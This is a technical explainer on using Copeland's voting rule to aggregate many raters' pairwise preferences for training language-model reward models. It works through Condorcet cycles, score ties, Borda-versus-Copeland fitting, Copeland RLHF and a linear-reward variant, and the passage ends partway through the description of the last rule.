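# Copeland scoring of AI responses from many raters, and how often preference cycles tie the scores

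## How Copeland scores work and why a cycle produces a tie

Copeland's rule compares every pair of options, gives a point to the one that more voters prefer, and ranks the options by their total points. The rule comes from the theory of elections, but developers who train language models on human judgements face much the same task. Several people compare candidate answers to one question and disagree, and the developers need a single verdict for training. Here the options are responses (candidate outputs of an AI system to a given prompt), and the voters are raters (people, or in some cases models, that judge which of two responses is better).

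Majority preferences can form a cycle. Most raters may prefer A to B, most may prefer B to C, and most may still prefer C to A. Some responses then get equal points, and a training signal made of those points cannot distinguish between them.

### Three raters and a circle of majorities

In this example, three raters rank three responses (A, B and C) to one prompt from best to worst. The first ranks them ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB.

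| Pair | Rater 1 (ABC) | Rater 2 (BCA) | Rater 3 (CAB) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, by 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, by 2 to 1 |
| A or C | A | C | C | C, by 2 to 1 |

The last column is the majority tournament, a record of which response most raters prefer in each pair. For n responses it has n(n − 1)/2 entries, so 3 for three responses, 6 for four and 10 for five. Here A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Three or more responses that beat one another in a circle like this form a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied the problem. The cycle appears only when the three raters' votes are added up, because no single rater's preferences are circular.

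A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. A tournament can have at most one, and this tournament has none because every response loses a contest. A response's Copeland score is the number of contests it wins. A beats only B, B beats only C, and C beats only A, so each has a score of 1. A score tie occurs when two or more responses have the same Copeland score, and a top tie is a score tie for first place. Here all three responses are in a top tie, so the scores don't rank them.

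Adding more raters in the same proportions does not break the tie. With 300 raters, each contest ends 200 to 100 and each response still has one win. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) states the example in proportions, with a third of the population behind each ranking and a two-thirds majority on every pair.

In a cycle of three responses, all three majorities can reach two-thirds, but they cannot all exceed it. A rater with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three verdicts "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because agreeing with all three would be circular. The three majority shares therefore add up to at most 2, so the smallest is at most two-thirds, and at least a third of the raters disagree with that majority.

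### Even splits

If four raters split two against two on a pair of responses, neither response wins, so the rule needs a convention for awarding points. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) expresses this convention as a parameter α between 0 and 1, the number of points each side receives after an even split. The most common choice is half a point, which is what "Copeland score" usually means. Some authors give each side zero, and the oldest version gives each side a full point.

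The choice can decide who wins. Suppose two raters rank four responses BACD, a third ranks them ACDB and a fourth CDBA. B beats A 3 to 1, A beats both C and D 3 to 1, and C beats D 4 to 0. B ties with both C and D.

| Response | Even split worth 0 | Worth 1/2 | Worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If each response in a tied pair gets zero points, A comes first alone, although B beat A and no response beat B. If each gets a full point, B comes first alone. If each gets half a point, A and B tie for first even though there is no cycle, since every majority prefers the response that comes earlier in the order B, A, C, D.

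Even splits are a separate source of score ties and are easier to eliminate than cycles. They cannot occur if an odd number of raters all judge every pair and may not answer "equal". Liu and colleagues assume for much of their analysis that there are no even splits, arguing that a more precise comparison can always settle an evenly split pair.

### Origin of the rule

Ramon Llull, a thirteenth-century Catalan philosopher who wanted a reliable way to elect abbots and bishops, proposed the full-point version. *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems* (Hägele and Pukelsheim, 2001) presents an edition of his earliest text on the subject and dates it to between 1274 and 1283. In Llull's text, the electors vote on every pair of candidates and mark a dot beside the winner's letter, or beside both letters if the vote is tied. The candidate with the most dots takes office. The rule is now named after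 Copeland, whose seminar paper *A Reasonable Social Welfare Function* (1951) circulated in mimeograph at the University of Michigan.

Llull already provided for top ties. The electors were to vote again on the leaders and, if that failed, to draw lots.

In a later tract, dated 1 July 1299, Llull replaced counting dots with successive elimination, where the winner of each contest meets the next candidate. This was much faster because sixteen candidates need only 15 contests instead of 120, which Hägele and Pukelsheim estimate would have taken 10 to 20 hours. It also always produces one winner, provided no contest is tied. But on the three-rater cycle, the order of the contests decides the result, because the last candidate to enter always wins. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C, but if B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A.

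### From pairwise labels to a reward

Language-model training usually turns raters' judgements into numbers by way of a reward model, a model that gives each response one number, its reward. The raw material is a set of preference labels, each of which records that a rater saw a prompt with two responses and preferred one of them. To connect labels with rewards, developers commonly adopt the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend on their rewards r as follows:

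P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is a logistic function of the difference r(A) − r(B). Equal rewards give a chance of one half, a difference of 0.69 gives two-thirds, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the rewards until the labels, taken together, are as probable as possible. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high expected reward, less a penalty for moving away from the base policy, which is the language model as it stood before this training. (Ernst Zermelo published a probabilistic method for the same kind of data in 1929, which Faliszewski and colleagues class as a variant of Copeland voting.)

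Rewards are numbers, which have an order, so they cannot reproduce a cycle. To match the two-thirds majorities of the three raters, r(A) would have to exceed r(B) by 0.69, r(B) would have to exceed r(C) by 0.69, and r(C) would have to exceed r(A) by 0.69. These differences would add up to 2.08, but the three differences must always add up to zero. The best Bradley–Terry fit to the nine labels makes all three rewards equal and so predicts an even chance on every pair, even though two of the three raters agree on each.

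Replacing the logistic curve with a different one would not help. Liu and colleagues require only that whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher reward, by any amount. They prove that, when no pair of responses splits the raters evenly, such a reward exists if and only if the majority tournament contains no Condorcet cycle. A cycle rules it out because the reward would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. The proof that such a reward exists when there is no cycle uses a fact about Copeland scores.

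### Why score ties and cycles coincide

When no pair of responses splits the raters evenly, the Copeland scores of n responses all differ if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle among them.

Suppose first that all n scores differ. The only possible scores are the n whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, so each occurs exactly once. The response with n − 1 points beats every other response. Removing it leaves the other scores unchanged, because those responses all lost to it. The response with n − 2 points therefore beats all the others that remain. Repeating this step until one response is left ranks the responses so that each beats everything below it. A cycle would require at least one lower-ranked response to beat a higher-ranked one, so there is no cycle.

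If no pair of responses splits the raters evenly, two responses can have the same score only if there is a cycle. Suppose X and Y each have s wins, and X beats Y. Y's wins are then all over responses other than X. If X beat all of those responses too, it would have at least s + 1 wins, counting its win over Y. So Y must beat some response Z that X does not beat. Since there are no even splits, Z beats X. X therefore beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, which is a cycle.

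The second half of the proof shows slightly more than the theorem needs, because it places any two responses with equal scores together in a cycle of three. Liu and colleagues prove that a tournament with a cycle of any length also contains one of length three, so a search for cycles need only examine triples. The proof above also supplies the missing direction of their theorem about rewards. In a tournament without cycles, the Copeland score is a suitable reward because the winner of each contest is higher on the list and has more points.

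When no pair of responses splits the raters evenly, the share of prompts with a tie in the Copeland ranking equals the share with a cycle. Someone who wants to know how often the scores will fail to rank all the responses can therefore look up how often majority preferences form cycles, which election researchers have measured for decades.

When an even split gives each response half a point, the equivalence fails in both directions. The four raters above produced a tie without a cycle. A cycle without a tie takes five responses. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. D beats all three but loses to E, and E beats A, loses to C and splits evenly with B. The scores are 1 for A, 1.5 for B, 2 for C, 3 for D and 2.5 for E. All five differ, although A, B and C form a cycle.

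If raters never split evenly on a pair of responses, only certain sets of scores are possible. Claesson, Dukes and colleagues (2022), in *Counting tournament score sequences*, give the test that H. G. Landau published in 1953. When the scores are arranged from lowest to highest, the lowest k must add up to at least k(k − 1)/2 for every k, and all n must add up to exactly n(n − 1)/2. This is necessary because any k responses have k(k − 1)/2 contests among themselves, and each contest gives one of them a point. Scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0 have the right total for four responses but fail the test, because one of the bottom two must have won the contest between them.

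With three responses, there are two possible score patterns, 2-1-0 and 1-1-1. There are four patterns with four responses, nine with five, and 22 with six. In each case, only one pattern has no ties, and its scores run from n − 1 down to 0, where n is the number of responses.

### Ties for first place

A developer who only wants the best response may care about a tie for first place but not one between third and fourth. Starting at four responses, lower scores can tie while one response leads alone.

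Four responses have six contests between them, so their scores add up to 6. If one response wins all three of its contests, the scores are 3-2-1-0 when the other three form an order and 3-1-1-1 when they form a cycle. If no response wins three, the highest score must be 2, because four scores of 1 or less add up to at most 4. The only possible scores are then 2-2-2-0 and 2-2-1-1.

The three raters from the first example can produce every pattern with a cycle, depending on where they rank a fourth response, D.

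| Score pattern | Three rankings that give it | Condorcet winner | Cycle | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-2-1-0 | ABCD from all three raters | A | No | A alone |
| 3-1-1-1 | DABC, DBCA, DCAB | D | Yes | D alone |
| 2-2-2-0 | ABCD, BCAD, CABD | None | Yes | A, B and C |
| 2-2-1-1 | ABCD, BCDA, CDAB | None | Yes | B and C |

If the scores are 3-1-1-1, the cycle is among the three responses below the winner, so the scores identify the best response but don't rank the others. In 2-2-2-0, the top three responses form the cycle, and the scores show only that D is worst.

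In the pattern 2-2-1-1, all four responses belong to one cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats A), but their scores are not all equal. B has two points and A has one, so the Copeland ranking puts B above A, although raters prefer A to B by 2 to 1. A cycle always produces at least one tie, but it can also cause the scores to rank one response above another that most raters prefer, and counting ties does not detect these reversals.

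With four responses, first place is tied whenever there is no Condorcet winner, because the top score is shared in both patterns without one. For any number of responses n, a tie for first place also means there is no Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner has n − 1 points and every other response has lost at least once, so it has fewer.

At five responses an exception appears, in which one response leads alone without being a Condorcet winner. Four of the nine possible score patterns have a Condorcet winner with 4 points. The other five are 3-3-3-1-0, 3-3-2-2-0, 3-3-2-1-1, 2-2-2-2-2 and 3-2-2-2-1, and only the last of these has a sole leader. Three raters with the rankings ABCDE, DBEAC and CEADB produce it. A beats B, C and D and finishes first with 3 points. B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, and each of them also beats E, so they have 2 points apiece. E finishes last with 1 point,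 from its win over A.

A case like this can count for or against the rule. Colomer (2013), in *Ramon Llull*, says Llull's exhaustive comparisons are more effective at producing a winner than Condorcet's system, and cases like this are one reason when there are five or more responses. But the winner here depends on the convention that all wins count equally, and most raters still prefer E to A.

Over any set of prompts without even splits, the rate of top ties is at most the rate at which there is no Condorcet winner, which is at most the rate of cycles. The cycle rate equals the rate of ties anywhere in the ranking. For three responses, all three rates are equal. For four, the first two are still equal, but the cycle rate can be higher because one response can beat the other three while those three form a cycle, giving scores of 3-1-1-1. For five or more, all three rates can differ. A study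 that reports only how often there was no Condorcet winner therefore gives a lower bound on the rate of ties anywhere in the ranking and an upper bound on the rate of top ties.

The gap between the extremes can become very wide. If every possible majority tournament counts equally, as Malinovsky and Moon (2022), in *On Round-Robin Tournaments with a Unique Maximum Score*, suppose, the share with a sole leader is one half for four responses and tends to one as the number of responses grows, while the share with no tie anywhere falls towards zero. (Counting tournaments equally differs from impartial culture, the more familiar assumption that each rater's ranking is drawn at random with all rankings equally likely.)

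### A tied score is defined but uninformative

In the three-rater cycle, all three responses have a Copeland score of 1. These scores are well defined, and a program will compute them without an error. But when the scores are used as rewards, only the differences between them affect the Bradley–Terry probabilities, since adding the same constant to every reward leaves each probability unchanged. Three scores of 1 therefore give no information about which response is better, just as three scores of 0 would not.

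Three responses can also tie because the raters are evenly split. If a different group divides exactly in half on all three pairs, each response gets half a point from each of its two comparisons, for a score of 1. The group with the cycle produced the same scores, even though it had a two-thirds majority on every pair. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell whether the raters had clear majority preferences or were evenly split.

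Copeland scores ignore the size of each majority, so a win by 51 per cent earns the same point as a unanimous one. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, A to D, in which this matters. D is the Condorcet winner, with 53, 52 and 51 per cent support against A, B and C. Among the other three there is a cycle, in which 51 per cent prefer A to B, 51 per cent prefer B to C, and 54 per cent prefer C to A. The Copeland scores are 3 for D and 1 for each of the others. The Borda score, which is the average share of raters who prefer a response to each of the others, is 52 per cent for D, 50.7 for C, 49.3 for B and 48 for A. It separates all four because C's win was larger than the other wins in the cycle. In the original three-rater example, the Borda scores also tie, because each response has two-thirds support against one rival and one-third against the other, an average of one half.

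Stanford University's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on pooling the preferences of many people, calls the Borda score a "soft Copeland score", a name that is easy to confuse with the Copeland score itself. One can produce a tie when the other does not, so a result about one does not carry over to the other.

Training continues when tied responses receive equal rewards. The trained model produces those responses in the same proportions relative to each other as the base policy did.

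## Training a reward model on majority-vote labels

Raters can compare only a few responses to each prompt, whereas training needs a reward for any response the language model might produce. Copeland scores alone are therefore not enough, and developers need a reward model that extends the raters' judgements to new responses. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, propose a small change to the usual fitting procedure that makes the rewards follow Copeland scores. They keep the Bradley–Terry formula but first settle each pair of responses by majority vote, so that the fit uses the verdict and not the individual votes. They call the method Copeland RLHF. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a language model on such a reward model.)

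### Ordinary fitting follows Borda scores

Suppose five raters compare three responses. Three raters rank the responses ABC, and the other two rank them BCA. The last column of the table gives the rewards from an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to all 15 labels, with A's reward set to zero.

| Response | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Copeland score | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
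| A | – | 60% | 60% | 2 | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1 | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0 | 20% | −1.24 |

A is the Condorcet winner, but B gets the highest reward. The fitted model gives B a 58 per cent chance of beating A, although 60 per cent of the raters prefer A.

This happens because ordinary fitting ranks responses by Borda score. To see why, write p(i,k) for the share of raters who prefer response i to response k, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) for the logistic function. If every pair has the same number of labels, the fit minimises

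L = −Σ p(i,k) log σ(r(i) − r(k)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. The slope of L with respect to r(i) is the sum over k of σ(r(i) − r(k)) − p(i,k). At the minimum every slope is zero, so for each response i

Σ p(i,k) = Σ σ(r(i) − r(k)), summing over all k other than i.

The left side is i's Borda score times the number of rivals. The right side is the total support that the fitted model predicts for i. Adding σ(r(i) − r(i)) = 1/2 to both sides makes the right-hand sum run over all the responses. The right side is then an increasing function of r(i), and this function is the same for every response. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward, and responses with equal Borda scores have equal rewards.

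*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a June 2026 survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, traces the equation to Zermelo's work of 1929. Anderson and colleagues drew the conclusion about Borda rankings in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF in 2024. The result assumes that every pair has the same number of labels and that each response's reward can be set independently of the others.

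### One label for each pair

Copeland RLHF replaces each share p(i,k) with 1 if a majority prefers i to k and with 0 if a majority prefers k to i. Each pair then contributes a single term to the loss:

L = −Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), summing over all pairs.

The derivation goes through unchanged, except that the left side of the equation is now a count of contests won. If w(i) is the number of majority contests that response i wins, the best fit satisfies

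w(i) = Σ σ(r(i) − r(k)), summing over all k other than i.

The count w(i) is the Copeland score, so by the same argument, responses with higher Copeland scores get higher rewards and tied responses get equal rewards. Xiao and colleagues state this as a lemma and prove it together with the Borda result, since the two cases differ only in their labels.

Copeland RLHF takes the majority vote before fitting, so each pair counts once, however many raters judged it. In ordinary fitting, a pair with fifty labels affects the rewards more than a pair with five, and the rewards no longer reliably follow Borda scores. If the raters split evenly on a pair, the loss used by Xiao and colleagues omits it and their proof no longer applies, so they assume that the number of raters is odd or that ties are broken arbitrarily. Entering the tied pair in both directions, each with half weight, would also work.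 The rewards would then follow the usual Copeland scores, which give each response half a point for an even split.

If only one rater judges each pair, that rater's label is the majority label, and the two methods are identical.

### Two fits worked through

In the three-rater cycle (ABC, BCA and CAB), each response wins one contest. The equation for A is 1 = σ(r(A) − r(B)) + σ(r(A) − r(C)), and the other two have the same form. Equal rewards solve all three, because σ(0) = 1/2. At equal rewards, the gradients from the labels A over B, B over C and C over A are the same size and cancel out.

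Four responses with the rankings ABCD, BCDA and CDAB have Copeland scores of 2 for B and C and 1 for A and D. The rewards therefore take two values. Let d be the gap between them. B meets one response with the same reward and two with the lower one, so its equation is

2 = σ(0) + 2σ(d) = 1/2 + 2σ(d).

This gives σ(d) = 3/4, so d = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. This value also satisfies the equation for A, since 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 1. The fitted model therefore gives B a 75 per cent chance of beating A, although two of the three raters prefer A to B.

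### Fits without a finite solution

The equations have a solution only if there is a cycle. If A beats B and C, and B beats C, then A's equation is 2 = σ(r(A) − r(B)) + σ(r(A) − r(C)). Both terms on the right are below 1 for any finite rewards, so they cannot add up to 2. Moving the rewards further apart always lowers the loss, so the fit never converges.

The same problem arises whenever every response in some group beats every response outside it, because raising the whole group's rewards by the same amount always lowers the loss. A Condorcet winner is such a group with only one member. Four responses can have four score patterns, and only 2-2-1-1 gives a finite solution.

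This leaves a gap in the proof that Xiao and colleagues give. They set the slopes to zero, which presumes a finite minimum, and then use the lemma to show that a Condorcet winner gets the highest reward. But a Condorcet winner among n responses has n − 1 wins, which the n − 1 terms on the right can never reach. (Halpern and colleagues state the Borda theorem only for a finite minimum.)

Regularisation closes the gap. Suppose the developer adds a penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of the squared rewards, where λ is a small positive number. The minimum is now always finite, and the equation becomes

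w(i) = λr(i) + Σ σ(r(i) − r(k)).

The right side still increases with r(i), so for every λ above zero, a response with a higher Copeland score gets a higher reward. Responses with equal scores still get equal rewards under the penalty.

The size of the gaps, however, now depends on λ. For three responses with scores 2, 1 and 0, the gap between neighbours is 1.76 if λ is 0.1, and the predicted chance that the first response beats the second is 85 per cent. If λ is 0.01, the gap is 3.39 and the predicted chance is 97 per cent. Developers may not add an explicit penalty on rewards, but weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) or stopping training early has a similar effect.

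### What tied rewards do to the trained model

If training on the rewards reaches its exact optimum, as Halpern and colleagues assume, the trained model has a simple form:

trained probability of a response ∝ base probability × exp(βr).

A larger β lets the model move further from the base policy. The trained model's odds of giving one response rather than another are the base policy's odds multiplied by exp(β × difference in reward). For tied responses the difference is zero, so the odds stay the same as under the base policy, whatever the value of β.

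If the base policy produces the three responses in the cycle 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, the trained model does too, so the raters' labels have had no effect.

The four-response example shows what happens when the scores tie in pairs. The base probabilities below are invented. The rewards come from the fit above, where B and C each have a reward ln 3 higher than A and D.

| | A | B | C | D |
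|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland score | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Base policy | 45% | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Trained, β = 1 | 30% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Trained, β = 2 | 15% | 15% | 60% | 10% |
| Trained, β very large | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0% |

Training shifts probability from A and D to B and C, as the scores require. C remains four times as likely as B in every row because it started that way, even though two of the three raters prefer B to C. The trained model ends up giving C 80 per cent of the time, a figure that comes entirely from the base policy.

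In practice, a reward model will seldom give two tied responses exactly the same reward, because it computes all its rewards from shared parameters fitted to finite data. Halpern and colleagues point out that a small gap in reward can shift a lot of probability when β is large. With β at 20, an accidental difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 7. The choice between the tied responses then depends on fitting error, which is hardly better than leaving it to the base policy.

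Xiao and colleagues argue that the three responses in the symmetric cycle should each have a probability of one third. Their reward model produces this result if each response's probability is proportional to exp(r). If exp(r) is also multiplied by the response's probability under the base policy, the result holds only when the base policy gives all three responses the same probability.

### The voting axioms that Copeland RLHF satisfies

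Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, judge a rule by the axioms it satisfies. Xiao and colleagues consider four:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y.
- Majority consistency: if more than half the raters put the same response first, it comes first.
- Condorcet consistency: if there is a Condorcet winner, it comes first.
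- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority verdicts form a complete order without cycles, the rule returns that order.

Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting, like the Borda count, satisfies only Pareto optimality of the four criteria. It fails all of the other three for the five raters above. Three of them rank A first, A is the Condorcet winner, and the majority verdicts give the order ABC, but the fit returns BAC.

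Copeland RLHF satisfies all four. A response that most raters put first is a Condorcet winner, which always has the highest Copeland score. When the majority preferences have no cycles, the scores rank the responses in the same order as those preferences. For Pareto optimality, suppose every rater prefers X to Y. Any rater who prefers Y to a third response Z must also prefer X to Z. X therefore beats Y and everything that Y beats, so it has at least one more win than Y.

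Three of these axioms apply only when the majorities agree on a winner or an order. Pareto optimality applies only to pairs on which the raters are unanimous. None of them constrains the rule when three responses form a cycle with a two-thirds majority on each pair, so a rule can satisfy them all and still return a tie.

The proofs also assume that every rater ranks all the responses to the prompt and that the rewards are unrestricted. If the reward has to be a linear function of a response's features, these guarantees no longer hold in full. The Borda result has the same limitation because no linear rule reproduces the Borda count, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes.

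Complete data on four responses require 30 judgements from five raters who judge each pair separately, compared with six from one rater. Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs many more raters and labels.

### Whether the size of a majority should count

Majority labels leave out the margin of preference, as Copeland scores do, and Xiao and colleagues describe a drawback of this. If three raters prefer one response and two prefer another, a model that always gives the majority's choice ignores the other two raters. They suggest that giving the responses 60 and 40 per cent of the time would be fairer. Ordinary fitting preserves the information needed to do this, because it sets the rewards 0.41 apart, which corresponds to a 60 per cent chance that the first response is preferred. Under Copeland RLHF, the two responses have scores of 1 and 0, and the gap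 between their rewards depends only on the regularisation.

Margins can also break ties. In the four-response example, the Borda scores are 67 per cent for C, 56 for B, 44 for A and 33 for D. An ordinary fit to the same three rankings would separate all four responses. C scores higher than B because all three raters prefer C to D, but only two prefer B to D. Majority labels remove that difference, so B and C tie.

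Defenders of majority labels can reply that counting margins also has odd effects. If the five raters judged only A and B, A would win by 60 per cent to 40 under either rule. Adding C puts B ahead of A in the Borda ranking, although every rater thinks C is worse than B and nobody has changed their mind about A and B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same five rankings for a group choosing its favourite colour, and calls it counterintuitive that Borda scoring picks red when three of the five people put blue first.

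Halpern and colleagues write that Borda scores generally favour broadly acceptable responses over those with deeper but narrower support. They report the classic criticism that this gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also warns that Borda-like fitting can underweight an intense majority preference and overweight broad second choices. It suggests that this, as well as safety training, may make models feel like "the safe average".

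But Copeland scores can also depend on which other responses are on the list. In the rankings ABCD, BCDA and CDAB, D always comes immediately after C, as a slightly worse paraphrase of C might. Without D, the other three responses form a cycle and all tie. Adding D leaves B and C tied for first, and A and D tied for last. Language models often produce several versions of one answer, so such cases may not be rare. Halpern and colleagues discuss this sensitivity to near-copies as a weakness of Borda-style fitting, and the example shows that using majority labels does not remove it.

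Majority-vote labels can also be defended by treating the minority votes as mistakes. Suppose one response is better and each rater independently picks it 70 per cent of the time. A majority of five is then right about 84 per cent of the time, and the size of the majority mostly reflects how hard the comparison was. This argument is good when raters judge whether a program runs or a sum is correct, but much weaker when they disagree because they want different things. Cycles among consistent raters more naturally suggest the second kind of disagreement.

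Xiao and colleagues propose that a model should ideally represent each group of raters in proportion to its size, so Copeland's rule is not their final goal either. As a simple approximation, they suggest using the share of raters who put each response first. For the five raters, this gives A 60 per cent, B 40 per cent and C nothing. For the three-way cycle, it gives each response a third. Ordinary RLHF does not achieve proportional representation in general, and a method that uses only majority labels cannot, because the labels do not record how many raters put each response first.

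### How common majority labels are

Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent deployments reduce preference labels to the majority vote before fitting and disregard the margins as noise. They name no products but cite eight works. Three are developers' accounts of their own models: OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), and Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (both 2022). The other five are research on training methods, data sets and the history of the field. The developers' accounts are at least four years old, so they are weak evidence about how companies label data now.

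Xiao and colleagues, however, say that each pair usually has only one rater, because a second would double the cost. With one rater, the majority label is the same as that rater's label.

Even when developers take a majority vote, they get a Copeland ranking only if they have a majority result for every pair of responses to the prompt. Many public data sets have only two responses per prompt. In those data sets, reducing the raters' votes to a majority label affects the gap between the two rewards but cannot create a cycle or a tie among three responses.

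### Losses that imitate voting rules

Copeland RLHF needs votes from several raters to label a pair. In *Differential Voting* (January 2026), An, Nakshbandi and Du look for losses that work on individual labels and still lead to the outcome of a chosen voting rule. They propose one for Copeland's rule, called Soft Copeland, and one for Kemeny's rule, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes.

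The Soft Copeland loss for one label is

−y s(Δ) + (λ/2)Δ².

Here Δ is the difference between the two rewards, and y is 1 if the rater preferred the first response and −1 otherwise. The function s rises with Δ but levels off in both directions, so once a response is well ahead, a larger lead adds almost nothing to s. This is meant to mimic a rule that counts wins and ignores their size. The squared term keeps the rewards finite. An and colleagues show that without it, the best difference for any pair with a majority would be infinite, much as in Copeland RLHF.

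They prove that for a single pair, the response with majority support gets the higher reward. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss also has this property, as they note, but it produces a Borda ranking when several pairs share the same rewards. The proof therefore does not establish that Soft Copeland ranks three or more responses by Copeland score. A second theorem shows that the softened scores become counts of wins and losses in the limit, but it counts wins by the model's own rewards, not by the raters' preferences.

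With the five raters, this difference can change which response wins. Averaged over the raters, the loss for a pair is −m s(Δ) + (λ/2)Δ², where the margin m is the share who prefer the first response minus the share who prefer the second. The loss still depends on the size of the margin, which is 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for A over C and 1 for B over C. When λ is very large, the reward differences stay small and s is nearly a straight line. Each response's reward is then proportional to the sum of its margins, which is 0.4 for A, 0.8 for B and −1.2 for C, so B comes first, as it does under Borda. When λ is close to zero, the order ABC gives the lowest loss, so A comes first. The strength of the regularisation therefore decides the winner, which it never does in Copeland RLHF with unrestricted rewards.

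An and colleagues tested their losses on synthetic preferences among five, seven or nine options, fitting a separate reward parameter for each option. Some of the preferences were cyclic and some were nearly tied. Soft Copeland reliably found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable but was erratic when they were nearly even. The Bradley–Terry loss failed to find the winner in the cyclic and nearly tied cases. An and colleagues did not train a language model or use labels from human raters.

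## Copeland ranking when the reward model is linear

The guarantees of Copeland RLHF assume that each response's reward can be set independently, but a real reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, so raising one reward changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge and colleagues study a simple model of this kind, a weighted sum of features, and adapt Copeland's rule to it.

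### Responses as points and raters as weights

In this setting, which they call linear social choice, each response is a list of d numbers, its features. A reward model is a list of d weights θ, and the reward of a response with features x is

r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d.

Each rater also has a list of weights, unknown to the developer, and ranks the responses by the weighted sum of their features. Halpern and colleagues explain that this corresponds to one way of building a reward model, in which the developer removes the last layer of a pretrained language model, uses the model's internal representation of a response as the features, and fits only the weights. Developers often train the representation too, so the linear model is a simplification.

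Many rankings are infeasible, meaning that no weights produce them. If three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, a positive weight ranks them in one direction and a negative weight in the other. The other four possible rankings are infeasible. With two features, the ranking changes only when the weight vector turns past a direction that gives two responses equal rewards. Each pair has two such directions, so m responses have at most m(m − 1) feasible rankings. That is at most 12 of the 24 possible rankings for four responses, and at most 90 of about 3.6 million for ten.

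*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) shows that a linear reward with d features can produce every ranking of up to d + 1 responses, unless the responses are arranged in some special way in feature space. Since representations usually have hundreds of features, a linear reward can put a handful of responses to one prompt in any order. The restriction to linear rewards matters because the same weights must be used for every prompt.

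### How a fitted reward can overrule every rater

Pareto optimality (respect for unanimous preferences) is defined as before, but pairwise majority consistency now applies only when the majority order is feasible, in which case the rule must return that order.

Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting can fail both. In the example below, two raters have the weights (2, 3) and a third has (−1, 0).

| Response | Features | Raters 1 and 2 | Rater 3 | Bradley–Terry reward |
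|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (12, 6) | 42 | −12 | 0.82 |
| B | (6, −3) | 3 | −6 | 0.32 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −0.05 |

The first two raters rank the responses ABDC and the third ranks them DCBA. The best fit to their 18 labels has weights of about (0.061, 0.015) and ranks the responses ABCD. This violates Pareto optimality, because all three raters prefer D to C. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the majority order is ABDC and a linear model with weights (2, 3) would produce it.

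The fit goes wrong because one pair of weights must fit all six comparisons. The loss on a comparison depends on the difference between the two responses' features, which is (13, 5) for A and D but only (−1, 1) for D and C. Small changes in the weights therefore alter the loss on A and D much more than the loss on D and C. Large weights would fit the unanimous pair better, but the raters disagree about the other five pairs, and a confident prediction on a disputed pair produces a high loss. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares the effect to a limited budget that goes mostly to comparisons that are frequent or have large feature differences. It also shows that the same failure can occur with a single rater if the weights must have a fixed length.

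Ge and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the logistic curve. Every loss that is strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing, fails both axioms for some set of responses and raters, except degenerate losses for which zero weights are already optimal. Their proof uses six responses in two dimensions.

### Why majority verdicts are not enough

Using majority labels fixes the problem in this example because the majority order is feasible. Ge and colleagues prove that fitting to majority labels always satisfies pairwise majority consistency in the linear model. However, it can violate Pareto optimality, as can any other linear rule that uses only the majority tournament.

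The proof uses nine responses with four features. Eight have a single nonzero feature, equal to 1 or −1. The ninth has the features (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5) and beats all the others. Its reward is at most four-fifths of the largest absolute weight, while one of the eight has a reward equal to that weight, so some response must rank above the ninth. For each of the eight, there is a set of five rankings in which every rater prefers the ninth response to that one. All eight sets produce the same majority tournament, so a rule that uses only the tournament returns the same ranking for each set. Whichever response it ranks above the ninth, there is a set in which every rater prefers the ninth.

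### The leximax Copeland rule

Ge and colleagues therefore use both the majority verdicts and a list of the unanimous pairs. They call their rule leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (LCPO).

1. Compute each response's Copeland score.
2. For every unanimous pair, require the weights to give the preferred response the higher reward.
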